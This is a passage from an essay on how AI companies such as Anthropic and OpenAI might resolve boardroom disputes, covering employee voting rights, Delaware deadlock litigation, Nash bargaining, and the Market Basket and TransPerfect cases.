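If the rule requires a share of all employees, those who don't vote help the trust. If it requires only a share of votes cast, 600 people could outvote 400 even if the other 4,000 didn't vote. Most staff campaigns since 2018 attracted no more than a tenth of the workforce, so the choice of rule could easily change the result. The OpenAI employees' letter of November 2023 would have met any of these thresholds.

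Under the 2023 clause, employees could protect the trust by refusing to join a supermajority of investors. If Mowshowitz is right, their votes under the new charter would instead help the founders overrule the trust. But the founders would need those votes, so employees could still protect the trust by withholding them.

If the trust ended, the directors would still have some duties to the mission. Anthropic would remain a public benefit corporation, and according to the Reuters report, its directors would have to follow its public-benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T share. But those provisions leave directors a lot of discretion, and the founders would then choose the directors.

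### Is a vote better than a threat to leave?

A founder's dismissal would probably unite the founder and much of the staff, as it did at OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI's employees had no vote, so they had to threaten the company's survival by threatening to resign. If Class E lets Anthropic's employees help to overrule the trust, they could get the same result without a credible threat to resign. The company could keep working during the vote, and the count would settle the outcome.

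A formal employee vote would also make opposition less risky. Employees who signed OpenAI's letter put money and jobs at risk, so their signatures were some evidence of how much they cared. An employee who votes for a popular founder risks almost nothing, and a vote cast out of mild preference counts as much as one from someone who would quit over the issue.

Giving employees votes would also shift influence among them. Fifty hard-to-replace researchers may have more power to obstruct a decision than a thousand salespeople, but with one vote per employee they would have only fifty votes. They could still threaten to leave after losing, so a formal vote would add to the informal power of the most valuable staff, not replace it.

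The trustees' best response would be to explain themselves early, which OpenAI's directors failed to do. Anthropic's trustees would know that the staff might vote on their powers, so they would have a reason to build support before anything urgent happens. They might also become too cautious. If they acted only when they expected employees to approve, they could do little to restrain the founders except on matters where the staff already disagreed with the founders.

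Employees' own wealth could influence their votes. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of people who had been there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. An employee who reached the limit had at least $10 million in stock and kept at least $8 million. Anthropic was then worth $61.5 billion, and the price range it set in November 2026 implied a value of up to $1.4 trillion. At the top of that range, her remaining shares would be worth about $90 million even if new shares had halved her stake. If the trust held back a model and the share price fell by 10%, she would lose $9 million.

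Class E has no economic rights, so an employee could in principle sell all her ordinary shares and keep her vote. That would remove the financial motive. The listing makes such sales much easier once any restrictions expire, but the employees most confident in the company are probably the least likely to sell.

The more serious weakness is that executives decide who the employees are. If people lose their Class E stock when they leave, as its purpose suggests, the company can change the electorate by hiring and dismissing people. Suppose 2,600 employees would defend the trust and 2,400 would vote with the founders. The founders' side would gain a majority if the company replaced 101 defenders with supporters of the founders, or hired 201 more supporters. The electorate could also shift without anyone planning it. Anthropic had little more than 800 employees in spring 2025, so later recruits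 could outnumber the people who joined when the trust was new, and they might think differently about it.

Delaware's courts offer some protection because they closely examine any step directors take mainly to thwart a stockholder vote. The courts might not uphold a mass dismissal just before the vote. Years of ordinary hiring, or the dismissal of a few outspoken people for reasons the company kept private, would be much harder to challenge. In Britain, a government body can supervise the ballot that Google DeepMind's staff are seeking. Anthropic's employees would apparently have to rely on the company's own procedures and a lawsuit.

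Secrecy would also matter, because a company can usually find out how its registered stockholders voted unless it has promised them a confidential ballot. Without that promise, an employee who opposed the founders would have to trust her managers not to look up her vote, or not to hold it against her. A visible vote could also draw people to the side that seems to be winning, as the running count at OpenAI probably did.

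Anthropic could reduce the advantage of controlling the payroll by letting people keep their Class E vote for a year after they leave. Dismissing a critic would then not take away her vote in a dispute already under way. But former employees who had moved to OpenAI or Google could help decide who controls Anthropic. A shorter period, or one that applied only to people the company had dismissed, would limit this risk.

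## How do boards and their opponents get out of a deadlock?

A vote ends a dispute only if the losers accept the result and the staff cooperate with the winners. Otherwise the company may reach a deadlock, in which no party can both make a decision and get it carried out.

The simplest deadlock is a tied board, which OpenAI avoided by one vote in November 2023. A tie favours whoever prefers the status quo, because the old policies and usually the old directors stay in place. FindLaw's *Del. Ct. May Appoint Custodian When Shareholder Deadlock Bars Election of Quorum* describes a company whose shareholders, four siblings, could not agree on any directors in 1998. All nine incumbents stayed on until the five outsiders left during 1999, leaving only the siblings on the board.

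Two bodies in a company can also each claim the authority to decide. Suppose Anthropic's trustees replaced the directors they elect, the new directors dismissed the chief executive, and the founders said the vote was invalid. Staff, banks and suppliers would not know whose instructions to follow.

Sometimes everyone knows who has the authority to decide, but the board can't find people to carry out the decision. OpenAI's directors were in this position in 2023, so an extra vote would not have helped them.

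### Asking a court who holds office

Section 225 of Delaware's corporation law lets any stockholder or director, or an officer whose post is in dispute, ask the Court of Chancery to decide whether the election, appointment, removal or resignation of a director or officer was valid. If there was no valid election, the court can order one, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, says the court can also determine the result of other stockholder votes. Anthropic's trust and its founders' company each hold a share of stock, so either could ask the court whether a vote to end the trust's powers had passed.

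In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, Laster (2026) applied two tests to the dismissal of Arthur T. Demoulas, the chief executive of Market Basket, a New England grocery chain. The directors had to follow the rules on meetings and votes and act in good faith for the company. By trial, nobody disputed that they had followed the rules. Demoulas had to prove that they had acted in bad faith, and he failed.

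Suits under section 225 should be quick, because the court considers little beyond who holds office. Market Basket's directors filed theirs on 9 September 2025, the night they dismissed Demoulas (*Verified Complaint Pursuant to 8 Del. C. § 225(a)*, 2025). Laster ruled seven months later, on 20 April 2026. That is fast for a lawsuit with a trial, but much slower than the deadlock at OpenAI, where the directors gave in after five days.

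The court can decide who runs the company in the meantime, usually on condition that nobody does anything outside the ordinary course of business. At an AI company, the two sides might well disagree about whether releasing a new model is ordinary business.

A court ruling can't force employees to keep working. WilmerHale's findings suggest that OpenAI's directors would have won a section 225 suit, but the engineers could still have left.

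### TransPerfect and the forced sale

When stockholders or directors are deadlocked, section 226 of the same law lets any stockholder ask the court to appoint a custodian, an outsider who exercises some of the company's powers under the court's supervision. The court can appoint one if the stockholders are too divided to elect directors, or if a split among the directors threatens the business with irreparable injury and the stockholders can't end the split.

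A court-appointed custodian normally has to keep the business going, and the court can limit the role further. *Delaware Chancery Court Appoints Custodian for Deadlocked Corporation* (Pileggi, 2009) reports that the court gave one custodian limited time and authority at a company two brothers owned equally. At the translation company TransPerfect, the court went much further and ordered a sale.

Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe founded TransPerfect in 1992. They broke off their engagement in 1997 but went on running the company as joint chief executives. Elting owned 50 of its 100 shares. Shawe owned 49 and controlled the last one, which belonged to his mother. The bylaws provided for three directors, but only the two founders served after 2007. A third director could have broken their ties, but the stockholders had to elect one, and each founder controlled half the shares.

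*Shawe v. Elting* (Seitz, 2017), the Delaware Supreme Court's majority opinion, describes how each founder then blocked acquisitions, hiring, pay and office leases to force concessions from the other. Shawe read thousands of confidential emails between Elting and her lawyers. The company stayed profitable but made no acquisitions after 2013, though acquisitions had generally brought in 16.5% to 20% of its annual revenue. The head of sales called the feud "the number 1 reason people leave to go to work at competitors."

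| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 May 2014 | Elting asks for a custodian to sell the company |
| 13 August 2015 | The Court of Chancery grants her request after a six-day trial and failed mediation |
| July 2016 | The court issues detailed terms for the sale |
| 13 February 2017 | The Delaware Supreme Court upholds the decision |
| November 2017 | The Court of Chancery approves a modified auction |
| 15 February 2018 | It approves the sale |
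| 3 May 2018 | The Supreme Court upholds the sale |

The Court of Chancery considered two milder options. One was to leave the founders alone, but the court thought their feud was already damaging the company. The other was to appoint a third director to break ties, but both founders were fairly young, so an outsider might have had to settle their quarrels for decades.

Shawe resisted throughout, with what the Delaware Court of Chancery later called "an aggressive campaign of collateral litigation" against Elting, her husband, her advisers, the custodian and others. Shawe's mother sued in April 2017 to force a stockholders' meeting (LexBlog, 2017). Shawe eventually kept the company by buying Elting's half, reportedly for $385 million. The final rulings came almost four years after Elting's petition (Fox Rothschild).

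One Supreme Court justice dissented, arguing that section 226 did not allow a court to sell a solvent company over its owners' objections. The majority answered that the alternatives had failed and that selling the company whole would protect its 3,500 employees better than selling its assets. According to the law firm Cole Schotz's *Delaware Court Orders Sale of Solvent Company’s Stock Despite Shareholder Objections*, the case prompted a bill to restrict such sales.

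A similar tie could arise at Anthropic if its board can split three to three between the trust's directors and the founders' side. Neither side could vote out the other's directors, so a stockholder could ask for a custodian by showing irreparable injury, which in *Shawe* included harm to morale, reputation and customer relationships. The trust might regret the request, because a custodian would normally have to continue the business, which would presumably include training and selling models, and the highest bidder in a forced sale might have no interest in the mission.

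### Officials and clauses agreed beforehand

The custodian law also covers charitable corporations without stock. Anyone who applies for a custodian at one must send a copy of the application to Delaware's attorney general within a week, according to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 226*. The attorney general can then oppose both factions or sue the directors, but can't vote on the board. The review of OpenAI's restructuring took a year, so in a fast-moving dispute officials may be more useful as mediators whom neither side wants to offend.

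The people who write a charter can also agree in advance on how to break a deadlock. A casting vote gives the chair a second vote in a tie. It works instantly, but whoever holds it wins every tie, so the two sides may fight over who becomes chair. Anthropic's founders avoid this in their shared vote, which follows the public shareholders' vote if the founders can't reach a majority.

Business partners often agree on a buy-out clause, under which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. Suppose a company is worth 100 and each partner owns half. If one partner names 40, the other can buy a half worth 50 at that price, so the safe price to name is 50. The clause works badly if one partner is short of cash. A partner who can raise only 30 cannot buy at 31, and so has to sell a half worth 50 at that price. At an AI company the clause is nearly useless, because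 Anthropic's trust owns no equity to sell and the OpenAI Foundation could not afford to buy out its fellow shareholders.

Arbitration is private and can be fast if the contract sets a deadline, but the arbitrator needs a question with a definite answer. The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in 2025 was meant to answer one such question, whether OpenAI had reached AGI. A panel could also judge whether a model had passed an agreed safety test, but it would struggle to judge whether a board still trusted its chief executive, which was the issue in OpenAI's crisis.

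### What each side gets by walking away

If the legal exits are too slow, the two sides have to bargain. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to such problems in 1950. Suppose the company is worth 100 if the board and its opponents agree. Let a be the board's outside option and b its opponents' outside option. If the board gets x, Nash's solution is the x that makes this product as large as possible:

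(x − a)(100 − x − b)

The product is largest when both brackets are equal, so

x = (100 + a − b)/2

As with the developer and its cloud supplier, each side gets its outside option plus half of the gain from agreeing. Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: it leaves no gain unclaimed, treats identical sides identically, gives the same result whatever units each side uses to measure its gains, and gives the same result if options that nobody would have chosen are removed.

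Suppose an agreement is worth 100 in total, and the board and its opponents divide equally what they jointly gain by agreeing. If walking away is worth 40 to the board and 20 to its opponents, the joint gain is 40 and the split is 60 to 40. If walking away is worth 5 to the board and 60 to its opponents, the joint gain is only 35 and the split is 22.5 to 77.5. The charter can be identical in both cases. A rival's offer to hire the whole staff might raise the opponents' figure from 20 to 60, and the prospect of a company without staff might cut the board's from 40 to 5.

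If the two figures add up to more than 100, the parties are better off apart. The Court of Chancery took roughly this view of Elting and Shawe.

The formula assumes that both sides know the figures. Suppose the board would get 5 without a deal and its opponents would get 60 by leaving, but the board thinks they would get only 20. The board then expects 42.5 from a deal, while its opponents expect 77.5. Those demands add up to 120, more than the 100 available, so the talks will fail until the board learns more. OpenAI's directors got this kind of information from the rising count of signatures.

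### Delay and the terms of a settlement

Delay helps the side whose outside option holds its value longer. In the example where the board's outside option starts at 40 and its opponents' at 20, a month of conflict might reduce the company's value from 100 to 80 and the board's option to 20, but leave the opponents' option unchanged. Each side would then get 40. The board would have lost 20 by waiting, while the opponents would have lost nothing. A board in this position should settle early or find a way to keep its outside option from shrinking.

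A chief executive's reinstatement can't be divided, so the parties have to divide other things, such as board seats, investigations, titles and the wording of announcements. A face-saving term is one that one side values more than the other minds granting. If departing directors value a statement that they acted in good faith at 10, and their opponents put the embarrassment of granting it at 2, the statement adds 8 to what the two sides can share. OpenAI's settlement paired Altman's return with an investigation of him.

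An interim leader lets both sides postpone the question of who will run the company. But an interim chief whom the staff come to like is hard to remove, so the appointment may end up settling the question. An outside review also postpones the question, and if the reviewer is independent, it gives the losing side a reason to accept the answer. Market Basket's reviewer, the law firm Quinn Emanuel, was not very independent. It advised the directors before they suspended Demoulas, investigated him, and then represented them against him in court.

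Directors acceptable to both sides can stay on after the dispute that led to their appointment ends. For years, two branches of the Demoulas family each appointed two of the seven directors of their grocery company and chose the other three jointly. If the parties can't agree on names, each can strike candidates from a common list until only as many remain as they need. A neutral director chosen by only one side may achieve little. When the Demoulas sisters proposed an experienced outsider in 2019, partly for his "mild demeanor", their brother refused to meet him.

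### Market Basket in 2014 and 2025

Two boards dismissed Arthur T. Demoulas, eleven years apart. The earlier dismissal collapsed within weeks and the later one held.

In June 2014 a relative who had usually supported Demoulas switched to his cousins' side, giving them a majority of shareholder votes. They replaced two directors, and the new board dismissed Demoulas for failing to give it information or meet its members. Most employees stopped work. Drivers and warehouse staff refused to deliver fresh food, many suppliers would not fill orders, and customers stayed away. All the stores eventually closed, according to one director's testimony.

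Demoulas has always said he had nothing to do with the walkout. The judge, Laster, did not believe him. Laster found that Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock their doors if his relatives dismissed him, although Demoulas never told the lieutenant to have any doors locked.

The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy. After six weeks, and talks that involved the governors of Massachusetts and New Hampshire, the cousins agreed to sell their 50.5% stake for $1.6 billion, according to Boston 25 News' *Ex-Market Basket CEO Arthur T. Demoulas won’t fight court ruling* (2026). Demoulas and his three sisters bought it with borrowed money, and he got his job back.

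The settlement led to another conflict because it left the sisters with about 61% of the votes and Demoulas with 28%, but he still ran the company as if he needed nobody's permission. From 2019 to 2023 the sisters elected three outside directors, who became a majority of the five-member board. In August 2024 those directors gave him five requests: budgets, board approval of projects over $10 million, presentations by other executives, no celebration of the 2014 walkout, and a successor other than his children.

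He complied with almost none of it. At the next meeting he asked each director in turn whether they would dismiss him. Bloomberg Law's *Grocery Chain CEO Claims Ouster Followed Dispute Over Budget* (2025) reports his testimony that the demand for budgets and the rejection of his children had shown him that his sisters wanted him out.

In April 2025 the three directors heard that Demoulas's lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides. They also learned that, without asking the board, he had paid employees $15 million in bonuses to mark the events of 2014. On 28 May they suspended him with pay, along with his lieutenants, his children and his brother-in-law. His supporters mocked the directors online, and two suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 of the company's properties to rally staff. A former insurance executive called for a boycott in the *Boston Globe*.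 But the stores stayed open. The directors dismissed Demoulas in September after mediation failed, and in June 2026 he said he would not appeal against Laster's ruling.

Ownership seems to be the main reason the outcomes differed. In 2014 the cousins could end the dispute by selling to a family group that wanted to buy. In 2025 the owners who opposed Demoulas wanted to stay, and the board repeatedly said that the company was not for sale, according to CBS News' *Market Basket board was justified in firing "imperious" CEO Arthur T. Demoulas* (2026). One director had valued the company at $4.8 billion or more the year before, so the sisters' shares would have cost roughly $2.9 billion. Even after a successful walkout, there would have been no obvious deal to end the dispute.

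The later board also acted before a walkout could start, suspending the people who, in Granovetter's terms, had the lowest thresholds and might have set off everyone else. Because the suspension was paid and reversible, employees had no clear moment to revolt. Customers were calmer too. Shoppers interviewed for Boston 25 News' *Longtime Market Basket CEO Arthur T. Demoulas’ ousting was valid, judge rules* felt sorry for Demoulas but kept coming for the low prices.

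The directors may not deserve credit for preventing a revolt, because there may have been none to prevent. WBUR (2025) reported that Demoulas denied planning a stoppage, and his director of operations, Joe Schmidt, told GBH (2025) that the allegation was "just frankly not true". One of the three directors admitted that he had not checked the rumours, and a retired executive had told the directors in January that he doubted there would be a walkout. Quinn Emanuel's investigators later found several employees who confirmed that the lieutenants had encouraged a walkout, and the judge, Laster, did not believe Demoulas's denials. But Laster had to decide only whether the directors acted in good faith, so he did not need to determine how many people would have stopped work.

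Market Basket's employees did not need another employer in 2014, because they meant to return once Demoulas did. A grocery chain loses sales within days if deliveries stop, but an AI company can keep selling access to its existing models for some time. A strike would therefore probably hurt an AI company more slowly than losing its staff to a rival would.

### What can a board prepare?

*There's Only One Boss* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, concludes from the Market Basket ruling that good process often decides such cases and that strong results do not protect a chief executive. Preparation matters at least as much outside court, where the OpenAI directors lost.

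A board needs its own lawyers and information. At Market Basket, the corporate secretary was also Demoulas's personal lawyer, and her draft minutes left out his question about whether the directors would dismiss him. The directors hired Quinn Emanuel for themselves and the company, then formed an executive committee that excluded a fellow director they thought would warn him. The court accepted both steps. ArentFox Schiff's *No Advance Notice Required* explains that a board may also act without giving the chief executive notice.

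The objection to preparing in secret is that it destroys trust the board might still have repaired. Directors may legally keep quiet about what they plan to raise at a regular meeting, but Akin, another law firm, warns that a court can cancel their decision if they made misleading statements about those plans. Boards could avoid some of the secrecy by permanently retaining their own lawyers and hearing from several executives at every meeting, so that neither looks like the start of a coup. But executives may then tell the board less. Staff with direct access to directors may also use it in their own disputes, so the board has to check their accounts before acting on them.

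A board also needs someone ready to take over. Market Basket's board chose Don Mulligan, who had been the company's chief financial officer for 26 years, and other executives had kept the stores running during the suspension. By mid-2026 Chuck Casassa was the company's president, according to Boston 25 News' *Tewksbury-based Market Basket receives prestigious recognition*. But approaching a successor can start the fight. In January 2025 one director approached a close friend of one of Demoulas's sisters as a possible interim chief without discussing it with the full board, which made it easier for Demoulas to argue that the directors worked for his sisters. An insider is more acceptable to staff but may side with the old leader, as Mira Murati did at OpenAI. If a board reviews its emergency successor every year, whoever is chief executive, having a name ready is less likely to suggest that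 it plans to remove the current one.

The board should also decide beforehand what it will say in public. Market Basket's directors hired three public relations firms before the suspension. On the day, they gave interviews and justified the suspension by citing "credible allegations" that Demoulas and his allies were organising a walkout. A public explanation can be rebutted, can expose witnesses and may lead to a defamation suit. One director told a reporter that Demoulas had reportedly said he would rather "burn it all down" than not be in charge, but later admitted at the trial that he didn't know who had told him this. A board can reduce these risks by collecting a few documented examples and getting the witnesses' consent before it acts. If it has no examples it is willing to publish, it will probably struggle to persuade a workforce that admires the person it is dismissing.

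Finally, supply contracts should survive a change of leader. Many of Market Basket's suppliers joined the 2014 revolt by refusing orders. An AI company can try to negotiate contracts that don't let its cloud provider cut capacity, withhold promised money or end a licence because the chief executive has changed. Suppliers will want something in return, such as a higher price or a longer minimum commitment, and a longer commitment makes the company more dependent on them.

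In 2023, a promise from Microsoft not to recruit OpenAI's staff would have protected the board more than any guarantee of computing power. Such a promise may be hard to enforce, especially in California. In 2010, the US Justice Department sued six technology companies over agreements not to solicit one another's employees. A no-recruitment promise would also take away the staff's best way to correct a board's mistake.
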